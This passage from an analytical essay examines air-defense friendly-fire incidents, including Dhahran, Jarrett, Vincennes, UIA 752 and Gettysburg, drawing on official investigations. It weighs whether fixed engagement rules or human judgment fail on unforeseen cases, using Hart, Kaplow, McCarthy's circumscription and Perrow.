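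In Saudi Arabia and Israel, Patriots stayed in permanent positions to guard cities and bases. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to theirs, but American commanders decided against it because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. The Project Office therefore learned of the drift from Israel, on February 11. Its officials considered the Israeli experience atypical because they assumed nobody else ran a battery for eight hours or more at a time.

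They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. They presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

A restart would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The crew could see how long their battery had been running but did not know that it mattered, and the Project Office officials who did know were unaware of how long the batteries were running. Those officials also never did the one-line calculation that would have given them the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data.

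The crew may have known that night that a missile was coming but had no target to shoot at. Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, a newsgroup post summarizing an Aviation Week article, blamed the Scud's unusual speed, which exceeded limits in the software. GAO's later and closer study is more reliable on the cause, but Orr also reported that the system did not display the Scud, even when others notified the crew of it by voice and data link. If Orr's report is right, switching between automatic and semi-automatic mode would not have helped the crew.

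### A ship's gun and the friends around its target

On the day of the Dhahran attack, the American frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri with rounds from its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun for destroying missiles that have got past a fleet's other defenses. According to a US Navy fact sheet, the Phalanx performs every step itself, from searching for targets and evaluating threats to firing, assessing the kill and ceasing fire. Like Patriot, it has an automatic mode, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

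Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions, with Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. Missouri's crew launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw a missile away from a ship, and Jarrett's gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri. One passed through an empty guest cabin, and nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* gives these details and places the burst during a real attack, when Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles and a British destroyer shot one down.

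The military news site TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the incident later that day. In this version, Jarrett's gun did not fire during the real attack because the missile was out of its range. That afternoon, the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a likely missile. Missouri's crew then launched chaff, although there was no missile.

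According to both accounts, the gun was in automatic mode, and neither mentions an order to fire at the chaff. The human decision came earlier, when the crew set the mode. The US Department of Defense wrote that the gun "malfunctioned" but named no fault. The gun may have worked as designed, since chaff is meant to fool radars. But chaff soon drifts with the wind, and neither account explains how the gun identified a drifting cloud as a fast missile. If a part did fail, the Jarrett incident was as much an equipment failure as an unforeseen case.

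Stray Phalanx fire may have killed an officer on a neighboring ship 16 months before the Jarrett incident. Navy Matters (2016), a weak source because it is a blog quoting Wikipedia, describes a live-fire exercise in October 1989 in which a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then engaged it again as it fell. Rounds reportedly struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed the officer.

There is little evidence that the gun chose the wrong target by itself in a third Phalanx accident, though people often cite it as an example. On June 4, 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Yugiri's crew rescued the two aviators, who had ejected. A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), but Japan's Defense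 Agency concluded otherwise in October. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake.

That finding shows that a person gave an order, but not which mode the gun was in. The officer may have released the gun to select its own target, or he may have approved a target it had already selected. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* adds that the towed target was made of radar-reflecting material to make it easier to lock onto. But the plane approached the ship ahead of the target. An unofficial entry, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, gives the A-6's speed as 340 knots and puts the target 5.5 to 6 kilometers behind it, so the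 target would have reached any given point 31 to 34 seconds after the plane. The Navy had bought the Phalanx to shoot at fixed-wing aircraft as well as missiles, so an approaching A-6 was the kind of object it was designed to hit.

### The drone that was supposed to turn away

In November 2013, a target drone hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville while its crew was practicing tracking off the coast of California. The failure aboard the ship was human and began with an assumption about the exercise. A team ashore had flown the drone straight at the ship and then commanded it to turn away, but it flew on. It punched a three-foot hole in the hull and gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million.

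NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that the ship's weapons system recommended firing at the drone and that the crew ignored the recommendation. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote in his report that almost everyone involved had thought a collision very unlikely. He concluded that "false confidence in the system" had made them slower to recognize the problem and respond to it.

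*Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (Navy Matters, 2019) quotes passages from the Navy's investigation that help explain the delay. In earlier runs, the ship's display had kept showing drones as inbound after they turned away, so the crew expected to see an inbound symbol for a drone that had already turned. A retired engineer who commented on the blog, and who had worked on other tracking systems but not this one, suggested that when a tracker loses a target that turns sharply, it may extend the old course for a while in case the target reappears.

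Many sailors also believed that shooting a drone with the close-in gun inside two nautical miles would shower the ship with fragments. The investigators did not know whether this was true and recommended a study. The drone could fly at 515 knots and cover those two miles in 14 seconds, so a crew that waited to be certain could lose the shot it considered safe. The range staff did not call "Rogue Drone" until 17 seconds after the impact.

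Ignoring a correct recommendation is the reverse of the automation bias described in the 2003 inquiries. The crew did so because their experience had taught them to discount that symbol. The control team on shore knew that its equipment had failed or malfunctioned several times that day, but it launched anyway and did not tell the ship about the problems.

### Which failures a better rule would have prevented

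In all four cases, someone other than the weapon's operator knew, or could easily have worked out, the fact that would have prevented the accident.

| Incident | What was unforeseen | The missing fact | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Duration: the battery ran for 100 hours | Tracking would fail after about 20 hours | The Project Office could have calculated it |
| Jarrett | A friendly ship beyond a decoy | Missouri was launching chaff | Missouri's crew |
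| Yugiri | A friendly aircraft ahead of the target | The plane had not yet passed | The A-6's crew |
| Chancellorsville | A failed exercise: the drone did not turn | The drone controls had been failing | The team ashore |

Dhahran is the clearest case for a better rule. An order to restart every eight hours would have kept the error at or below 20 percent and taken the battery offline for at most 90 seconds in every eight hours, or 0.3 percent of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so they could have taken turns restarting where their coverage overlapped. Crews could have followed this rule without using any judgment, but someone in the Project Office first had to doubt that crews in a missile war were switching their radars off every few hours.

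A simple rule that locked the gun until the pilot reported he was clear would also have saved the A-6. The Defense Agency's finding implies that Yugiri's officers were supposed to confirm the plane's position before firing. If so, somebody had foreseen the danger, and the accident was mainly a breach of procedure. The lock would have enforced that procedure, and waiting half a minute does no harm in an exercise. But the rule works only because a person supplies the fact that the approaching aircraft is friendly and has a target behind it, which the gun could not have worked out from speed and heading.

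Jarrett's case is harder because the obvious rule, never to fire toward a friendly ship, could have kept its gun from firing at a real missile. Chaff is meant to pull a missile off course, and one that flew through the cloud between the two ships might have continued toward Jarrett from the direction in which the rule forbade firing. A narrower rule could have required Missouri's crew to warn Jarrett before launching chaff, so that someone could briefly take the gun out of automatic mode. With a real missile on the way, the crews might not have had time for that warning, and the gun might have been out of automatic mode when it was needed.

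The Navy could have required Chancellorsville's crew to treat any drone still approaching at a set distance as a threat. But drones that had turned away still looked inbound on the display, so crews would have shot down harmless drones or learned to ignore the rule. The rule would have needed a second source of information, such as a call from the range confirming each turn. Without one, only someone who knew about the day's control problems had good reason to take the last drone's symbol more seriously than the earlier ones.

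Bode and Watts propose that meaningful human control of a weapon requires operators to understand how it works, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the machine's decisions. Alpha Battery's crew did not understand their weapon well enough, and Yugiri's gunnery officer did not understand the situation. Chancellorsville's crew were able to question the machine and disregarded its advice, but because they did not understand the situation, their skepticism made things worse.

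No single firing mode suits all these cases. A gun in automatic mode might well have stopped the drone that hit Chancellorsville, but Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode when it hit a friendly ship. Keeping the gun out of automatic mode is also risky. The US Naval Institute recounts that the crew of the frigate USS Stark had their Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi missile struck the ship in 1987.

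## Shootdowns in which people made the decision

An obvious response to such accidents is to leave the decision to people. On USS Stark, the crew alone decided whether to fire. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 of the crew, who never fired a weapon. Iraq was then at war with Iran, though not with the United States, and was attacking ships to cut off Iran's oil revenue. The United States wasn't at war with Iran either.

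### An hour's warning aboard USS Stark

Stark's crew had plenty of time. An American radar aircraft warned them about the Mirage at 8 p.m., the US Naval Institute recounts, more than an hour before the first missile hit. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a heavily censored copy of his report. At 8:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defense, to keep a close eye on the Mirage. The officer and his team assumed that it would fly harmlessly past, and they got ready to collect data for the report they would have to file afterwards. The last minutes went as follows:

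- 9:02 to 9:03: A petty officer told the tactical action officer that the Mirage would pass within four nautical miles. He then asked permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait".
- 9:05: The Mirage turned toward the ship from 32.5 miles away. Nobody in the combat information center, the room from which the crew follow and fight a battle, noticed.
- 9:07: The pilot launched his first missile. The tactical action officer now saw the turn on radar and had someone call the captain, who had gone to his cabin.
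- 9:08: The pilot launched his second missile. The crew sent two radio warnings, and at about this time the officer who was to control the weapons had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from the console.
- 9:09: The first missile hit.

The sailor who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet at 8:50 and had not come back.

The crew had some grounds for its guess. Iraqi aircraft had flown attack routes over the Gulf on May 13 and 14 and twice more that morning, and the staff who briefed Stark had called a deliberate attack on an American ship unlikely. But the same staff had warned that an Iraqi pilot might fire at a ship without identifying it. The crew could have prepared for that with very little effort, and without shooting at anyone, by filling the empty posts, sending the warning and tracking the Mirage with a fire-control radar.

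The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reported that Brindel wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised". Sharp did find faults, including a broken automatic tracker and a Phalanx that intermittently failed one of its tests. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported his conclusion that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. The faults might have made the crew miss, but they do not explain why nobody tried to shoot.

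### What Aegis recorded and what the crew of Vincennes believed

Less than 14 months later, on July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the same waters. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many targets at once and helps a crew engage them. Aegis also recorded what the radar detected and the buttons many of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry could therefore check the crew's testimony against data, which nobody could do for the Patriot battalion whose recorders had failed in 2003. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reports large differences between the testimony and the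 data.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Height just before launch | More than 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots and rising |
| Route | Inside its airway, about three miles from the center line | Off the normal airline route and moving into an attack position |
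| Type of aircraft | None, until a sailor entered "F-14" | F-14 |

The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of his two guns had jammed, and he was turning the ship so hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the desks around the crew. Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The aircraft had left an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, it was heading straight for him, and it did not answer the radio.

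The Mode II code probably came from a different aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification used a separate display to query transponders, and it accepted replies only from a chosen range of distances. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the display still accepted replies only from around the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could have answered, and the atmosphere that day could have carried its signal much farther than usual. The reply appeared only briefly, and the ship's main computers never connected it with the airliner.

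The crew had two chances to catch this error. The tactical information coordinator, who kept track of contacts, challenged the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but remained convinced it was an F-14. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the officer coordinating the air defense knew Iranian military aircraft transmitted both codes, so a Mode III reply did not contradict the first report. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule anyway. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the airliner had left 27 minutes late.

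The mistake about height is harder to explain. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a man under stress who is certain that he faces an attack may unconsciously reject figures that don't fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for the height. Or he may have swapped the two numbers. The explanation matters because a fixed format for spoken reports would deal with confused numbers but might do little for a man who was already certain of an attack.

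Someone on the ship may have read the wrong aircraft's figures, a possibility that Fogarty's findings leave open. The ship first gave the airliner the track number 4474 and then changed it to 4131. Two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected 4474 again. By then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link between ships. The similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

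The witnesses' memories warrant the same caution. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles from the ship. The tapes show it at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

### Aegis had not identified an airliner

Aegis measured a climb and received a Mode III code, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, though people sometimes say that it did and that the crew overruled it. Neither the climb nor the code proved that the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft used all the codes and at times followed the airline routes. The crew's radar displays could not show an aircraft's size. Even the true speed was ambiguous, since an Airbus usually climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

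Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A sailor had labeled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, as the ship's procedures required, and others later changed the label to F-14.

The design of the equipment still helped to mislead the crew. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height, which appeared only as a number on smaller consoles, and an operator had to move the transponder display's listening zone by hand. Bode and Watts, who include Flight 655 among their cases, argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". "Impossibly complex" fits Vincennes better than "minimal", because the crew interpreted the signals, passed reports by voice, chose the label and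 decided to fire.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the computers showed. Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false reports of height mattered. General George Crist of U.S. Central Command thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have decided whether Rogers fired. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the contact would still have been an unidentified aircraft flying at a ship in the middle of a battle, and an attacker might fly in the airway or use a civilian code as a disguise.

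Crowe's argument is reasonable for each sign taken separately. But a crew that believes an attacker would imitate every innocent sign can't be reassured by any of them, which leaves an airliner almost no way to show that it is harmless. The pilot's only remaining options were to answer the radio or turn away, and he probably didn't know that anyone was asking him to. Fogarty judged that the pilot was too busy climbing and dealing with air traffic controllers to be listening to the distress frequency. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14". Obeying a warning was also risky. Less than a month earlier, a British Airways pilot had turned when another American ship told him to and had nearly collided with a second airliner.

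The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, considered the same contact and judged that it was no threat. His reasons were that it would not pass close to Sides, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that his crew detected no military radar from it and that earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew took it for a regular airline flight. But the airliner was not flying toward Sides, and Sides was not fighting gunboats, so his judgment does not show that the Sides crew would have done better in Vincennes's position.

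One officer aboard Vincennes also recognized that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. He saw it slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers, who raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers was still weighing the evidence. He had planned to shoot at 20 miles but held fire because his crew had not detected a fighter's radar. But the officer he relied on for advice about the air threat believed the reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the console in front of him. He later told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

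The Stark disaster was on the crew's minds, and Fogarty listed it among the reasons for Rogers's decision. After that attack, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. This was a sensible response to a missed threat, but it also made a false alarm more likely.

The public heard the crew's account before the inquiry corrected it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the airliner had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor.

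### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators said in their 2021 final report that the crew had moved their mobile missile unit and had not realigned its radar with north, so every direction on the screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from somewhere else. According to the report, the operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his procedures required.

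On this account, the operator was in a worse position than the crew of Vincennes, whose consoles showed accurate figures. He could not have discovered the error by reading his screen more carefully. He needed someone with separate information, such as an air traffic controller who knew that a flight had just departed, but the failed link kept him from reaching anyone like that. The requirement for permission was a fixed rule, and obeying it would have protected the airliner. It would also have left him unable to respond if the unit had been attacked during the same breakdown.

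Almost all the evidence about the missile unit comes from Iran, whose forces fired. A Canadian government team, which had no access to the unit or its crew, reported later in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It criticized Iran for not supporting its explanation with evidence, and it blamed both the operator and senior officials, the officials in particular for leaving the airspace open.

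### USS Gettysburg

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. The two men in the first jet ejected before an interceptor destroyed it. The pilot of the second, about a minute behind, accelerated with his hand on the ejection handle, and the interceptor fired at his jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings.

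The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently during the deployment. The sailors on watch that night did not know the IFF was not working. Air Force Times, which also drew on the investigation, reports that they acted on an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

Because the crew did not know about the fault, they could not judge what a missing reply meant. Suppose one missile and 20 friendly jets are in the sky, and the missile never answers a challenge. If 2 percent of friendly jets also fail to answer, a silent contact has a 71 percent chance of being the missile, by the formula for silent contacts given earlier. If the ship's own equipment is broken and no jet's answer gets through, the chance is 5 percent. The crew would see the same silence in both cases, so they would have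 to know about the fault to tell which probability applied.

Other sources of information failed at about the same time. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced their main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble. Observers aboard Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

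The crew also knew too little about the other units' plans. Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the carrier strike group (the carrier and the ships that protect it), but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The ship had reached the Red Sea three days before the shootdown and had not taken part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders sent some of the strike jets to defend the ships instead. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. He knew the situation was unusual, but he did not have an accurate picture of which aircraft were still flying.

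The investigators judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options. The Navy's official summary, in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for colleagues speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The summary emphasizes the equipment less than the detailed findings do. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the service has since paid for software repairs.

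People could not stop the shooting quickly either. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us", and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship launched both interceptors within about a minute of each other, so only an almost immediate order could have saved the second jet. The crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

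### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

There is much less evidence about the three American F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti forces shot down on the second day of the 2026 war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation. Many people took the phrase to mean ground-based missiles.

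Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three jets. This does not necessarily contradict CENTCOM, because "air defenses" can include fighters. In June, Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, still called the newspaper's account uncorroborated. He was reporting on three men who said on Iranian state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait and caused the confusion. They also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, but this adds little support to the Journal's story, which had been public for three months. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which does not settle which weapon hit them.

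New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) favored the explanation that a Patriot battery shot down the three jets. It presented the loss as a warning about AI but offered no evidence that an AI system was involved. It did usefully question whether all three jets had failed to identify themselves. If each transponder had an independent 2 percent chance of failing, all three would fail together about eight times in a million. A common cause is far more likely, such as missing codes, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment or a pilot who did not challenge the jets.

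If a pilot did fire, a human decision caused the loss, as in the other cases described here. If a Patriot crew fired, the important questions would be, as in 2003, how the software had labeled the jets and which mode the battery was in.

Another American jet, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles in the area. It was not clear whether anything had hit the F-16, and the assessment did not explain how the mistake happened.

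### How expectation overrode the data

The crews of Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg had each formed an expectation before the critical minute, and each had some reason for it. Most Iraqi pilots had not attacked American ships. In the month before Flight 655, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Gettysburg's strike group had been under attack by real missiles and drones that night. A crew that ignored such experience would make more mistakes, because base rates are evidence.

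The crews did not look for the one fact that could have changed their minds. On Stark it was the Mirage's turn toward the ship, on Vincennes it was the altitude shown on the console, and on Gettysburg it was whether the IFF was working. The crews of Stark and Vincennes had the information available, so they needed someone whose job was to check it. Gettysburg's watch could not have discovered the IFF faults by studying the contact, so it needed a report from whoever knew about them.

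More time alone would not have been enough. Stark's crew had over an hour and spent most of it preparing for a harmless flight, while Rogers had less than four minutes during another battle. More time would probably have helped Rogers, because the airliner would have kept climbing and someone might have read its altitude aloud. It would have helped the Iranian operator only if he had regained contact with command or found the fault in his radar.

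Being calm did not guarantee a correct decision either. Stress may have distorted the reports aboard Vincennes, but the watch aboard Stark was calm until the last two minutes because it had not recognized the danger. The captain of Sides was calm and right, but he had the advantage that the airliner was not heading toward his ship. His decision is on record only because another ship fired, so these cases, like the Patriot losses of 2003, cannot show how often human judgment fails.

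## Why fixed rules fail on unforeseen cases, and whether broad judgment is the remedy

Engagement rules have failed in real defenses, and so have the people who supervised or replaced them. We can't tell from the accidents alone whether better-written rules would eventually stop failing. Theorists in law, computer science and sociology have given reasons to think they would keep failing, though some of those reasons apply to air defense better than others.

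### Rules that clearly apply and still go wrong

The best-known argument comes from H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and that someone has to take responsibility for deciding those cases. In a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he called this feature open texture and explained why better drafting can't remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in cases that never occurred to them. For example, people who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet have not yet considered whether to allow a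 child's electric car that makes a little noise.

Software criteria have no penumbra of unclear cases. If the limit is 150 meters, a jet at 149 meters meets it and one at 151 does not. Hart described the same way of writing rules, in which the drafter picks some features of the plain case and treats them as decisive, whatever other features a case has. He thought that lawyers who did this gained certainty by settling future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Designers of engagement rules write them this way deliberately, because a computer needs a definite answer within seconds.

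The Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so it was not a borderline case. An objection by another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, fits it better. His reply to Hart's lecture, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), gives the example of a group that wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. Schauer (2008) retells it in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule were almost certainly not trying to keep out memorials. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. This one example does not prove that, because the words settle most cases well enough. But it shows that a designer can remove all the vagueness from a rule and still get a wrong verdict in a case that the rule clearly covers.

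Hart also explained where fixed rules work. A rule against killing works because very few other facts about a killing change anyone's view of it, and the exceptions, such as self-defense, are easy to list. By the same test, a fixed rule suits an object falling toward a city at 1.7 kilometers a second, because almost nothing else about it would change a commander's decision to shoot it down. A fixed rule is much less suitable when all that is known about an object is that it is silent, fast and descending toward a radar, because one more fact, such as a nearby airfield, can reverse the decision.

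### Deciding before the event or during it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Courts decide what a standard requires afterward, as when they judge whether a driver's speed was reasonable. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to figure out what it requires. Rules are therefore better when the same situation comes up often, and standards are better when cases are rare and varied.

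A defense could replace "fire at anything that meets these four criteria" with "fire at anything a careful officer would judge hostile". That standard would have let the crew at the hypothetical port consider the adjacent runway. But legal standards rely on courts that can compensate a victim later, and no inquiry can compensate a dead pilot. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This matters to friendly pilots, who can follow a published corridor home but can't plan a flight around the judgment of an officer they have never met.

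Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided, not by how complex they are, so a rule can be long and detailed and a standard can be a single word. By this definition, a learned classifier is a very complicated rule, because training fixes its response to every possible input before the battle starts. But nobody can tell in advance what those responses will be, so pilots and commanders face the unpredictability of a standard even though nobody is exercising judgment at the time.

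Hart described an arrangement between fixed rules and broad judgment, in which a legislature sets a general aim, such as safe working conditions, and leaves the detailed rules to a body that knows the industry. In air defense, a headquarters could rewrite the criteria every day to suit the enemy's known weapons, the flights planned and the positions of the batteries. This would have answered the RAF board's complaint that whoever wrote the 2003 return procedures had not considered where the Patriots were. People would make the judgments hours ahead, when they had time. Daily rules would have helped USS Gettysburg less, because its commanders changed the jets' mission during the night.

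### Why no list of exceptions is complete

Adding an exception to the rules after each accident is a process that never ends. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research (not the McCarthy who reanalyzed the Tornado findings), explained why in *Circumscription* (1980). He considered what a program would need to know to cross a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list grows, someone can think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. He illustrated it with an "inventive dunce" who is given a puzzle about ferrying people across a river and proposes walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. He then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

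People don't check such a list before they get into a boat. They assume that it works unless they have some reason to think otherwise, and McCarthy tried to turn that habit into logic. For an air defense, the rule would look like this:

Criteria(*x*) ∧ ¬Abnormal(*x*) → Missile(*x*)

In words, a track that meets the criteria is a missile unless something about it is abnormal. The designer doesn't list every possible abnormality. Instead, the program assumes that the only abnormal tracks are those that its known facts, *A*, require to be abnormal. McCarthy's formula for this assumption, which he called circumscription, applies to any collection of tracks Φ:

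*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → Abnormal(*x*)) → ∀*x* (Abnormal(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

McCarthy's rule has the program assume that no more tracks are abnormal than its facts require. With no facts about faulty transponders, the program assumes that no track is abnormal and concludes that the silent jet is a missile. If someone then adds that a jet is overdue and that any track that could be that jet is abnormal, the conclusion no longer follows. Extra facts never cancel a valid conclusion in ordinary logic, so McCarthy needed a different kind of reasoning.

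Circumscription makes exceptions easy to add, but someone still has to discover them. McCarthy accepted this, and wrote that circumscription yields only a conjecture outside puzzles. A program might look for more facts before acting on the conjecture, or it might act at once, as Patriot's automatic mode did.

If software receives only height, speed, heading and IFF replies, its designers can specify an answer for every combination of the four. But they still can't separate two situations that produce the same readings, as the Tornado and a real anti-radiation missile apparently did for part of the descent. No exception based on those four readings would have helped. The crew needed some other fact, and broad judgment helps in such a case only if whoever is judging knows that fact or can get it.

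McCarthy also rejected the idea that probabilities would solve the problem, because people don't assign a probability to a bridge they haven't thought of. He was only partly right. A designer can set aside some probability for causes that nobody has thought of, although it is hard to decide how much.

### Accidents that come from interactions

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar conclusion from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that nobody can train, design or build for every eventuality in such a plant. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, names two properties that make a system vulnerable. One is interactive complexity, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in unexpected ways. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can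 stop it. Four things failed at Three Mile Island, including a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 resembles this pattern. A false track, an order to bring launchers to ready and a battery in automatic mode were each harmless alone. The coupling was about as tight as it could be, because once the launchers were ready, no further step was needed for a launch.

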